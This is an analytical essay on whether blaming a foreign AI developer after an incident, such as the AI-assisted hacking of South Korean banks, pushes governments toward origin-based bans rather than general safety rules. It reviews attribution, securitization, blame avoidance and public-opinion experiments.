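# How blaming a foreign developer for an AI incident changes the domestic policy response

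## What counts as blaming a foreign developer, and what responses can follow?

Most countries rely on AI models trained by companies in a few other countries. When such a model contributes to harm, the government where the harm happened has to decide whom to act against, and where the developer is based can affect that decision.

Suppose criminals use a foreign-made AI model to break into a bank's loan system and copy its customers' records. The government could ban the foreign company's models. It could also require every company that releases a model, including domestic ones, to make the model harder to use for hacking. Or it could penalise the bank for weak defences, or focus on finding the criminals. It could combine these responses, and a busy government may choose none of them.

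The claim to test is that blaming a foreign developer makes a government more likely to treat the incident as a matter of national security, ban the foreign product, and drop (or never start on) safety rules that would also bind developers at home. Political scientists use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. If the claim is right, a domestic model with the same weakness as the banned one is more likely to stay on sale under the same rules as before.

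### Incidents, developers and deployers

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Official usage is a little narrower. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "incident" for events that led to actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property, and classify near misses as "hazards". The wider definition works better for studying policy because governments react to near misses too. The bank theft counts under either definition, even if the model worked as its maker designed it, because Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse.

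The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it in a product or service. The attacker may be neither, and may only have paid for an account. In the bank example, the bank is only a victim. It would be a deployer if it had built the foreign model into its own customer chatbot and the chatbot had leaked the records.

Legal categories don't always match who trained the model. In the EU's AI Act, the closest term to "developer" is "provider". *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. So a domestic bank that puts its own logo on a chatbot running on a foreign model can be the chatbot's provider, and a complaint about "the provider" may then be about the bank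 rather than the foreign developer.

### What attribution means

Attribution is the public or official finding of who caused an incident. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, cautioned that the word's meaning depends on what the decision-maker wants to do with the answer. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, separates the technical, legal and political aspects of attributing cyberattacks, and this division applies to AI with some adjustment.

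Technical attribution identifies the system involved. In a cyberattack, investigators look for the machine that launched it, the person at the keyboard, and whoever gave that person orders. Finding one doesn't identify the others. If the attacker used AI, investigators also need to know which model and version it was, and whose computers it ran on. The clues include internet addresses, reused code, working hours and a computer's language settings, many of which attackers can fake. When hackers hit the French television station TV5Monde in 2015, a group calling itself the "Cyber Caliphate" claimed responsibility and posted Islamic State propaganda, but investigators later traced the attack to Russia.

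Legal attribution establishes who is liable. Between states, Eichensehr notes, it means attributing an act or omission to a state. Inside a country, a court or regulator has to find that the developer, the deployer or the victim company broke some duty. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the ways an AI system can be linked to an incident. It separates incidents the system directly causes, such as a self-driving car misreading a road signal and crashing, from intentional misuse, where the system may work as intended but a person uses it to do harm. The bank theft is misuse, so the developer's liability is far from automatic. Someone has to argue that the developer should have expected this use and made it harder. EU law calls misuse that a developer should have expected "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

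Political attribution is the choice of whom to name in public. In *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Rupp and Paulus (2023) studied its most formal version, in which a government ties a cyber operation to another state through official channels. They compared 164 cases from four countries: 109 from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and 6 from Japan. Governments name a culprit to mark the behaviour as unacceptable, to deter a repeat, or to alert the public, but doing so can expose intelligence sources and provoke the accused state. The governments stated how confident they were in the accusation in only a few cases.

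A public accusation can have unintended legal effects. After the United States and its allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack, insurers refused claims from domestic companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The insurers used the accusation to argue that their policies' exclusions for cyberwar applied.

Rupp and Paulus wrote about states accusing states. Accusing a foreign AI company is different because the company may have had no contact with the attacker. Officials or the press blame a developer in the weak sense when they identify the harmful system by its maker or the maker's country ("a Chinese tool"), and in the strong sense when they hold the maker at fault. It is important to distinguish the two, partly because weak blame is much more common right after an incident and may be enough to prompt a ban.

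### Foreign in what respect?

The word "foreign" can describe at least four things in an AI incident: the developer that trained the model, the host whose computers ran it, the attacker, and the owner of any company involved. A company that operates entirely within the country can still have a foreign parent, as TikTok's American business did when it belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a domestic criminal can run a foreign one on a rented domestic server without the developer knowing.

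The attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 combined several of these. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), an unidentified attacker used ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool from China, mostly with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The attacker added another Chinese model and the American model Grok through Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic. The main server was in Hong Kong. All of these makers are foreign to South Korea, so anyone describing such an incident has to choose which to mention. The officials in Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026) pointed to the Chinese tool, while AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) named both ARTEX and Claude Code.

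The nationality of a tool's maker can also influence judgments about who the attacker is. CrowdStrike, the American security company that analysed the bank attacks, judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker, partly because the prompts were in Chinese and partly because the tool was Chinese-made. The prompts are decent evidence, though a careful attacker could fake them. The tool is weaker evidence because it is open source, and CrowdStrike soon found a separate espionage group using it (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026).

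### The possible responses

Governments have roughly six kinds of response, and they often combine them.

- An origin-based restriction applies because of who made a product or where: a ban, a purchasing exclusion or a forced sale. One example is the Covered List, on which the US Federal Communications Commission puts communications equipment and services that Congress or other federal agencies have judged a national security risk, Huawei's among them. The commission keeps the list but does not make that judgement itself.
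- A general safety rule binds everyone who does a given thing, domestic or foreign. The EU's AI Act is the main example for AI.
- Enforcement of existing law needs no new rule. In 2020 American prosecutors indicted four members of the Chinese military for the 2017 hack of Equifax, a credit reporting agency, which exposed the data of 145 million people.
- Duties on deployers or victims put the burden on the organisations that use the technology or suffer the attack. After the Korean attacks a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of five banks, and its secretary promised to seek specific commitments on security spending (Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).
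- Diplomacy covers protests, joint accusations and sanctions against another state, such as those the United States imposed on North Korea over the hack of Sony Pictures.
- The last option is to do nothing. A state can suffer a cyberattack, collect extensive evidence of who did it and, as Eichensehr points out, still stay silent.

The line between an origin-based restriction and a general safety rule needs some care. The AI Act has special roles for foreign products. An "importer" is a person or company in the EU that markets an AI system under the name of someone established outside it, and an "authorised representative" is based in the EU and carries out a provider's obligations on its behalf. These roles exist because of where the provider is, but they don't make the Act an origin-based restriction. They give regulators someone within reach, and the safety requirements for the system itself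 are the same wherever it comes from. (The EU amended the Act in July 2026, through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to simplify how it is put into practice; the definitions here follow the earlier text.)

Enforcement that is ordinary on paper can work much like an origin-based restriction if it is selective. For example, a privacy regulator might block a foreign chatbot for breaking a data protection law that applies to everyone, but overlook the same breach by domestic chatbots.

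### Two claims in one

The claim that blaming a foreign developer leads to bans needs separate evidence from the claim that it does not lead to safety rules.

The restriction claim is that foreign blame makes an origin-based restriction more likely. It would be trivial to compare foreign developers with domestic ones here, because a government has little reason to ban its own companies for being its own. The useful comparison is between a foreign developer that people blame for an incident and a similar foreign developer that nobody has blamed:

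P(restriction | foreign developer, blamed) > P(restriction | foreign developer, not blamed)

The displacement claim is that foreign blame makes a general safety rule less likely. Here the comparison does run between foreign and domestic developers, for the same sort of harm:

P(general rule | foreign developer blamed) < P(general rule | domestic developer blamed)

Displacement means that a government adopts an origin-based restriction and, as a result, drops a general safety rule or does not adopt one. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that causal link. A ban and a general rule can come from different agencies under different statutes, and a legislature can pass both in one week. If it does, the case supports the restriction claim and counts against displacement. Public anger at a foreign company might even help pass a general rule that domestic firms had blocked for years.

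| Origin-based restriction? | General safety rule? | Restriction claim | Displacement claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supports it | Supports it only if the rule had a real chance and the restriction cost it that chance |
| Yes | Yes | Supports it | Counts against it |
| No | Yes | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| No | No | Counts against it | Shows little, since no restriction displaced anything |

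The top row is the easiest to misread. If a country bans a foreign model and has no safety rule for its own developers, the ban displaced a domestic rule only if one had been close to passing.

### Questions for every case

Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. Who was blamed? The answer should separate the developer from the attacker, the owner and the foreign state, and an official finding from a newspaper headline.
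2. What was adopted? Proposals don't count, and neither do measures that were already on their way. South Korean regulators considered looser network separation rules for banks after the attacks, so that the banks could use more AI in their defence, but Lee reports that they had been discussing the change since June, months before the attacks.
3. Whom does the measure bind? Its text matters more than the speeches about it. A law that names no country can be drafted so that only one foreign company meets its conditions, and a ban on foreign equipment puts its heaviest costs on the domestic companies that have already installed it.
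4. What became of the rules for domestic firms? Answering this means looking at bills and draft regulations from before the incident and checking whether they passed, shrank or died, and why.

Even good answers to these questions support only cautious conclusions, for two reasons.

One problem is that the cases are famous. A ban on a popular app stays in the news for years, while a regulator's quiet work to make a foreign company fix its product leaves little public record, so restrictions look more typical than they are. Relying on famous cases can also bias the evidence against displacement, because some disasters are remembered mainly for the landmark safety laws that followed. Governments also choose which culprits to name. According to Eichensehr, almost all public accusations of state-backed hacking until 2017 came from the United States, so the record largely reflects one country's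 practice.

Foreignness is also hard to separate from rivalry between states. Most of the well-known bans hit companies from China or Russia, and the governments that imposed them already saw those states as adversaries. A ban on a Chinese model after an incident may therefore be a response to China more than to a foreign developer, and might have come without any incident. To separate the two, researchers need cases where the blamed developer comes from a friendly country, such as when an American model causes harm in Europe or South Korea. Survey experiments can also do this by changing the developer's country and keeping the harm fixed. If developers from friendly countries face general rules or ordinary enforcement where Chinese ones face bans, rivalry explains more of the pattern than foreignness does.

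## Why might foreign blame lead to bans and not to rules for everyone?

A government can ban a foreign model and still write safety rules for every developer, so the displacement claim requires a reason why a government would stop at the ban. Political scientists have offered several possible explanations, mostly while studying other subjects. The explanations that cover both the ban and the absence of general rules matter more here than those that cover only the ban.

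### Deliberate harm and careless harm

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people fight over what caused a harm because the answer determines who has to fix it. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four types of cause. An accidental cause is fate or luck, as with a hurricane. An intentional cause is a person or group who knowingly did harm. An inadvertent cause is someone who acted on purpose but overlooked the side effects. A mechanical cause is something that carries out another's will, such as a machine.

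If people decide that the developer in the bank theft was careless, the obvious remedy is a standard of care. Such a standard is hard to confine to foreigners because a domestic developer could be careless in the same way. But if people decide that the developer, or the state behind it, wanted the theft to happen, a standard of care seems irrelevant, because governments try to keep saboteurs out rather than regulate the quality of their work.

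Stone's argument supports the restriction claim only if people suspect intent more readily when the developer comes from a rival country. That seems likely for a Chinese developer in the United States and much less likely for an American one in Germany.

The prediction is that officials will choose a ban when an incident is blamed on the developer's intent, and general rules when it is blamed on carelessness. A ban that officials justified only by carelessness would count against this. The test should use only statements made before the decision, because officials who have already settled on a ban have a reason to start talking about intent.

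### Security threats

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to E-International Relations, presenting an issue as a threat to survival is only an attempt to securitize it. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim, and leaders can then break normal procedures to deal with the threat.

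Buzan and his co-authors named three conditions that help an attempt succeed. The speaker has to follow the usual plot of a security argument, with a deadly threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs authority, such as that of a defence minister. Finally, the threat should resemble things the audience already fears. Blaming a developer from a hostile state helps meet this last condition because the audience already has past espionage and sabotage in mind.

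The exceptional measure doesn't have to be a ban on foreign products, but the officials who take over probably make one more likely. Once an issue counts as national security, security agencies handle it, and their [legal powers] mostly concern foreign threats. They can also act in weeks, while a safety rule for a whole industry takes months of consultation.

 

Security language can also be used against domestic companies. Many people who want strict AI rules argue that advanced AI itself threatens human survival. If a legislature accepted that argument, the exceptional measures would apply to domestic developers too. So the theory supports the restriction claim only when the audience sees a foreign actor as the threat.

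Stritzel (2007) criticised the theory's central concepts as vague and in tension with one another, which makes the theory hard to test. If "the audience" can be voters, a parliament or a few officials, almost any ban will seem to have had an audience that accepted it. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to name the audience in advance, then look for claims about national survival, acceptance by that audience, and an unusually fast or secretive procedure, in that order. A ban under ordinary privacy or product law, without claims about national survival, would be evidence for some other mechanism.

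### The appeal of an outside culprit

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular things than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave difficult decisions to others, and adopt positions that are clearly popular. Christopher Hood developed the idea in *The Blame Game* (2011). Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) use Hood's distinction between "blame makers" and "blame takers", and distinguish what officeholders do in advance to avoid blame from what they do after they are blamed.

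After the bank theft, domestic blame could fall on the bank for its weak defences, on the regulator that approved them, and on a minister who may have shelved a bill on AI security. A foreign developer is convenient for all three to blame, since it has no votes and probably few local employees. Banning its models is quick and visible, and most voters lose nothing by it.

The wish to avoid future blame may better explain why a government doesn't adopt a general safety rule. Such a rule needs a regulator to enforce it, and after the next incident people will ask why that regulator allowed the model. Proposing the rule can also look like an admission that it should already have existed. A cautious minister might avoid both problems by not proposing one.

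It isn't clear that deflecting blame works, though. In experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves found that leaders generally did better by accepting responsibility for a crisis, because people then thought more highly of their leadership. Politicians may still blame others if they believe it works. A bank facing lawsuits also has reasons unrelated to its popularity for blaming a foreign developer.

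If blame avoidance drives the response, we would expect the officials and companies most exposed to criticism to blame the foreign developer most, and opposition politicians to focus more on blaming the government. It would weaken this explanation if the push for a ban came mainly from the opposition, or from agencies that weren't responsible for preventing the incident.

### Who gains from a ban and who pays for a rule

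Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, particularly when it keeps competitors out. A ban on a foreign model removes a competitor for domestic developers, who can then win its customers. A general safety rule costs the same developers money for testing and paperwork, while everyone who might otherwise have suffered an incident benefits a little.

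Public demand for AI policy seems broad but shallow. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the group that read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

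Political messages did little to turn opinion into action. Reading a statement of both the benefits and the harms raised support for intervention by 4 percentage points, but reading either that statement or an optimistic one made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The survey was mostly about jobs, and an incident with identifiable victims might move more people to act. Still, if these results held, a politician who championed a general rule would have broad but lukewarm support against a few well-organised opponents.

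Domestic companies don't always prefer a ban to general rules. Those that build products on a cheap foreign model lose from a ban, and they may lobby against it as hard as the model's rivals lobby for it. A large developer may welcome a general rule if smaller competitors would struggle to comply, since Stigler's reasoning also applies to competition between domestic companies.

If commercial interests explain the preference for bans, domestic AI developers should support banning foreign models and resist rules that would also apply to them. In countries without such developers, no domestic company would push for a ban, and general rules would face less opposition. If those countries ban foreign models just as readily and pass just as few general rules, commercial interests are probably not the reason.

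### The race argument

Opponents of domestic rules often argue that restraint at home helps a rival abroad. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In the same speech, he warned them against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump made the domestic part of this argument, that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

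An incident involving a Chinese model could make China look like a dangerous rival, which favours a ban. It could also make falling behind China look dangerous, which counts against rules that would slow down American companies. Of the mechanisms here, this one gives the most direct reason for a ban to displace rules for everyone, because the fear that supports the ban also weakens the case for the rules.

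People who want rules can reply that a safety rule for every model on sale in a country also binds foreign sellers there, so it doesn't put domestic companies at a disadvantage in their home market, although it may still slow them down elsewhere. They can also point to China, which regulates its own developers and since 2023 has required security assessments for some public AI services. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has supported both limits on chip exports to China and transparency rules for American developers. In a *New York Times* essay in June 2025, he called a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument". The next month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill, even though supporters of the freeze had cited competition with China.

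If the argument about the AI race matters, foreign blame should hurt general rules most in countries whose developers are near the front, and legislators should cite the incident when they drop a bill. The period before the incident matters for comparison because opponents of AI regulation were already talking about China then, so a bill that fails afterward might have failed anyway.

### Pressures towards general rules

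Incidents also draw attention to a problem, and advocates who have wanted reform for years can use that attention to promote a solution they already have. Thomas Birkland studied such incidents in *After Disaster* (1997) as "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare events that do visible harm and come to the attention of the public and policymakers at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 helped break a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act required double hulls on both American and foreign tankers in American waters.

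Exxon was an American company, so this case doesn't show whether a foreign culprit would have led to the same law. But if focusing events work the same way for AI, general bills that were stuck before an incident should get hearings, sponsors and votes after it, even when the developer is foreign. If they stay stuck while a ban passes, the incident created a narrower opportunity for legislation than Birkland's account suggests. His account also allows that an incident may change nothing if no organised advocates have a bill ready.

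Companies that bring in the foreign product can also share the blame. A victim who can't easily sue a developer in another country can sue the domestic company that put the developer's model into a chatbot, and regulators have the same reason to start with that company. Once domestic companies are responsible for foreign models, they may prefer a common standard for which models they can safely use. If so, incidents with a domestic importer or deployer should lead to duties on domestic companies more often than incidents where the foreign developer dealt with customers directly.

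Evidence that domestic products have the same flaw can also weaken the case for a ban. In the Korean bank attacks, the attacker used both American and Chinese tools, which makes it harder to argue that the danger is limited to one country's models. If testers showed that domestic models gave a hacker the same help, banning the foreign one would leave most of the risk in place.

Such evidence is a good reply to people who think the foreign model is badly made. It will be less persuasive to people who think its developer answers to a hostile government, because a domestic model with the same flaw doesn't share that problem. If a ban goes ahead unchanged after the test results come out, fear about the developer's loyalties probably mattered more than fear about the flaw.

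### Workers who blame trade for automation

The closest research on shifting blame abroad is about jobs. Machines threaten many workers' livelihoods, but politicians complain far more about imports and immigrants. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, argue that moving jobs abroad has strong political effects because an identifiable group of outsiders benefits, whereas automation benefits no such group.

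Wu (2022), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for this shift in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey. Wu matched each respondent's occupation to an estimate of how easily computers could take it over, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). In the models with full controls, which cover about 1,800 people in the labour force, workers whose jobs scored higher were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. Going from 0 to 1 on the scale multiplied the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.6 for immigration and 1.4 for trade. The scores had no clear relationship with views on outsourcing, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

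These workers might have been right that trade was hurting them, so Wu repeated the analysis for people whose jobs face little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found the same pattern. That makes misplaced blame more plausible, but the study still shows only a correlation, and people in automatable jobs may differ from others in ways the controls missed.

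A later experiment, *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023), provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It gave some respondents direct cues about technology displacing workers. Republicans became more likely to want tighter immigration limits and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs, while people remained reluctant to support limits on the technology. This looks a lot like displaced blame, with people supporting restrictions on foreigners in response to a problem that technology caused.

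Telling people the real cause may do little to change which policies they support. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments by Baobao Zhang, which found that raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for preparing workers for future disruption.

None of these studies specified where the machines came from. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini 2021) did, and its result points in the opposite direction. Its 3,154 American respondents read a made-up news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In two of the four versions, automation was replacing the workers. One of these credited the technology to American firms and showed Cisco's headquarters, while the other credited it to firms in Europe and Asia and showed the headquarters of Alibaba, a Chinese company.

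Respondents then rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on imported cars, and regulations limiting any company's ability to replace workers with automation. Chaudoin and Mangini calculated what share of each person's total support went to each policy.

| Policy | Share when the technology was American | Change when it was foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automation | 28.2% | +2.3 points |
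| Tariffs on imported cars | 32.3% | −0.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Unemployment benefits | 39.5% | −2.1 points |

Blaming foreign technology led people to give more weight to a rule that would also bind domestic companies. Chaudoin and Mangini explain this by economic nationalism. Americans who want their country to be self-sufficient hesitate to restrict a technology that America sells to the world, but have less reason to hesitate when the technology comes from abroad. This is similar to the race argument but leads to a different conclusion, that foreign blame can make people more willing to accept a general rule because they no longer see it as an attack on a national champion.

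The effect is modest, and the experiment did not give respondents the option of banning the foreign machines. The only measure aimed at foreigners was a tariff on cars, which would not affect Alibaba's technology, so respondents who wanted a targeted ban may have picked the general limit as the closest option. Only 63% of respondents correctly recalled the cause of the layoffs, which may have weakened the measured effect. People may also think differently about losing jobs to a machine that works than about being harmed by one that is unsafe.

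Wu's experiment is better evidence that people will accept a measure against foreigners instead of one against technology, but Chaudoin and Mangini's is closer to an AI incident because it varies who made the technology. Neither experiment settles whether people who can have a ban would still want rules for everyone.

### Predictions for the cases

| Mechanism | What should happen after foreign blame | What would count against it |
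|---|---|---|
| Causal stories | Claims of intent lead to bans; claims of carelessness lead to general rules | Officials justify a ban purely by a careless defect |
| Securitization | An audience accepts a claim about survival, then leaders use exceptional procedures | A ban passes under ordinary law with no such claim |
| Blame avoidance | Those most exposed to criticism blame the foreign developer loudest | The push for a ban comes from people with nothing to answer for |
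| Interest groups | Domestic developers support the ban and resist the rule | Countries with no AI industry respond in the same way |
| Race argument | General rules fail most often in countries near the front of the race | Those countries pass general rules soon after the incident |
| Focusing events | Stalled general bills start to move | The bills stay stuck while a ban passes |
| Shared blame | Domestic importers and deployers get new duties | Only the foreign developer faces consequences |
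| Same flaw at home | Support shifts from the ban to a general rule | The ban goes ahead unchanged after the evidence comes out |

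## Does naming a foreign culprit change what the public wants?

Chaudoin and Mangini's experiment on factory layoffs is unusual because it varied where a technology came from. Researchers have more often studied cyberattacks, varying the accused country or the strength of the evidence and asking people what the government should do. A few have instead varied the nationality of a company or an AI model. Most of this work is relevant to the restriction claim, because it measures hostility towards foreigners or trust in them. Much less of it covers rules that would also bind domestic companies.

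### Retaliating against the accused country

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to compare scenarios in which intelligence agencies suspected another country of a cyberattack on the United States. For example, one scenario might give a 70% chance that China was responsible, and the other a 40% chance that the United Kingdom was. The scenarios also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation, and respondents said which course of action they preferred.

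Support for retaliation fell as the evidence got weaker. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, the public needed about 60% certainty before it would back a response, but this threshold depended on the suspect. At 50% certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

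Both countries are foreign, so the difference between them comes from rivalry rather than foreignness. This supports a narrower restriction claim, that people need less proof before acting against a rival. But the respondents were considering economic, diplomatic or military action against a state accused of attacking them, whereas the AI developer in the bank theft only made a tool that a criminal misused. The experiment also did not test displacement, since it offered no domestic rule to support or reject.

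It also matters who makes the accusation. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) reports two experiments on how Americans judge claims about who was behind a cyberattack. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly when independent observers endorsed a claim, and both responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. But when the claim came with a proposal for retribution from then-President Trump, Democrats seemed to withhold support for strategic reasons. So people can accept that a foreign culprit is to blame and still reject a punishment because of who proposed it. A proposed ban on a foreign AI model could lose support for the same reason.

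### Do people blame a familiar enemy?

In these experiments the researchers named a suspect, but after a real attack there may not be one for weeks. Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that people then blame countries or groups they already distrust. Ordinary citizens usually can't tell who carried out an attack, and sometimes can't tell whether there was one, so they depend on a narrow range of interpretations from political elites. Over time, Schulzke argues, this encourages conspiratorial thinking and makes it harder for voters to hold their government to account.

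If that is right, the restriction claim could hold even when investigators have found nothing. The public would assume the culprit was foreign, and calls for a ban might start before anyone knew which model the attacker had used.

Jardine and colleagues found that people facing uncertainty relied on their existing views of the suspected country, and gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. But uncertainty also made people more cautious about retaliation in general, which counts against the expectation that it leads to a rush to judgment.

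*Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023) provides a better test because it includes attacks by unknown actors. In the study, 3,036 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel judged whether randomly generated attacks were cyberterrorism. The attackers included foreign countries, jihadi groups, individual hackers and unknown actors. Across 21,238 responses, people were reluctant to apply the label when the attacker was unknown. If they had been assuming a familiar enemy was responsible, they should have been readier to use it. This doesn't refute Schulzke, because someone might suspect Iran and still want proof before calling an attack terrorism.

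*Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a real cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that they interpreted it to fit what they already believed. This is close to Schulzke's view of how people think, although the beliefs were about how threatening cyberattacks are rather than who commits them. Leal and Musgrave's results count against Schulzke's view of elites, since their respondents preferred independent experts to the government's own agencies.

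There is decent evidence that people need less proof against a rival once someone has named it, but little evidence that they come up with a culprit unprompted. After an AI incident, however, someone usually will name one, even if only in a headline about "a Chinese tool".

### Demand for rules after an attack

Blaming a foreign culprit can displace public demand for a general rule only if people would otherwise have wanted one. Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, found that attacks can create this demand. They showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of lethal or nonlethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Seeing these reports made people feel more threatened, which raised their support for strict cybersecurity regulation. After lethal attacks, people tended to favour making the government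 alert citizens to cyberattacks, while nonlethal attacks led to more support for oversight.

The experiment varied how deadly the attack was but not who was behind it, so it can't show whether people who felt the same fear would have supported a ban if the culprit were foreign. Some of the policies also limited privacy and civil liberties, so they are only loosely comparable to a rule requiring AI developers to test their models.

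*Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Support for surveillance did not depend on whether the attack was conventional or digital, or on whether anyone died. It did differ between countries. Israelis were generally more favourable to every kind of surveillance, and Americans were notably reluctant about security cameras, so a result from Israel may not hold in the United States. This study is compatible with the previous finding if people have settled views on surveillance and less settled ones on cybersecurity rules. If so, an AI incident could change opinion more on AI safety rules, which most people have thought about less than they have thought about cameras.

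### Judging foreign companies

A developer is a company, and people may not judge a foreign company as they judge a foreign state. *Does a company's origin matter in moral judgment?* (Dib-Slamani, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2020) tested this in Algeria and France. Some participants read about a company that took bribes, disturbed its neighbours with noise, and sold customers' personal data without consent, and others read about one that refused to do these things. The company's name sounded domestic, sounded foreign, or gave no hint of its origin. The foreign-sounding names were French in the Algerian survey and Chinese in the French one.

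The researchers expected people to judge foreign companies more harshly than domestic ones. This would have been a moral version of the "liability of foreignness", business scholars' term for the extra costs that firms face abroad. A company's origin did affect how people judged the good behaviour and some of the bad behaviour, but not consistently in the expected direction. Algerians sometimes judged foreign companies more favourably than domestic ones.

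This counts against a simple version of the restriction claim, in which people always think worse of a foreign company. It is weaker evidence about bans, because people's policy preferences can differ from their moral judgments. Someone might think that a French and an Algerian company behaved equally badly, and still prefer to ban the French one because Algerian regulators can't inspect its head office.

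Motive may explain some of the variation. *Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime* (Graves, Acquisti and Anderson, 2014) reports six experiments on Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the basic story, Tom Smith finds a security flaw in an insurance company's website and downloads 100,000 customer records. Each experiment changed one feature, such as the number of records, the cost of the breach, Smith's motive or how well the company had protected itself.

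In the experiments, people thought the crime was more serious when Smith took more records, and they wanted harsher punishment when the crime cost more. They considered an activist much less blameworthy than someone who did the same thing for money. Smith's nationality never changed, so the experiments don't directly test how people respond to a foreign culprit. But they show that the motive people attribute to someone can change how much they blame him for the same act. Naming a foreign culprit could therefore increase blame if it makes people suspect worse motives.

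### AI models with a nationality

There is some evidence that it does, at least for Chinese AI in the United States. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds, about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). About half the participants read that the chatbot was "DiscoveryAI" from a new American company, and the others read that it was "ZhengheAI" from a new Chinese one. Everyone was actually talking to GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, which was instructed to argue against the participant's view.

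Before the debate, participants rated their "human-like trust" in the model (whether it seemed honest and well-meaning) and their "functionality trust" (whether it seemed competent). The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect, and left functionality trust almost unchanged.

The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. On a 100-point scale where higher scores were closer to the chatbot's position, the average participant moved from about 25 to 36, and the shift was statistically equivalent under both labels. Liu and colleagues had predicted that people would resist the Chinese model more.

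In Stone's terms, Americans who doubt a Chinese model's intentions but not its competence may be quicker to suspect deliberate harm than carelessness after an incident. But a quarter of a standard deviation is weak evidence for this. The same people later changed their minds in response to the model's arguments, so mild distrust of a model doesn't necessarily affect how people deal with it. The experiment also didn't include an incident or any questions about policy.

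Attitudes to foreign AI may also depend on how much people trust their own institutions. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both domestic and foreign AI products. Those with more trust in institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek and rated its competence more favourably relative to ChatGPT's. The survey can't show that institutional trust causes this preference, and its respondents were disproportionately young students. Still, it suggests that a government with little public trust might struggle to persuade people that domestic models are safer.

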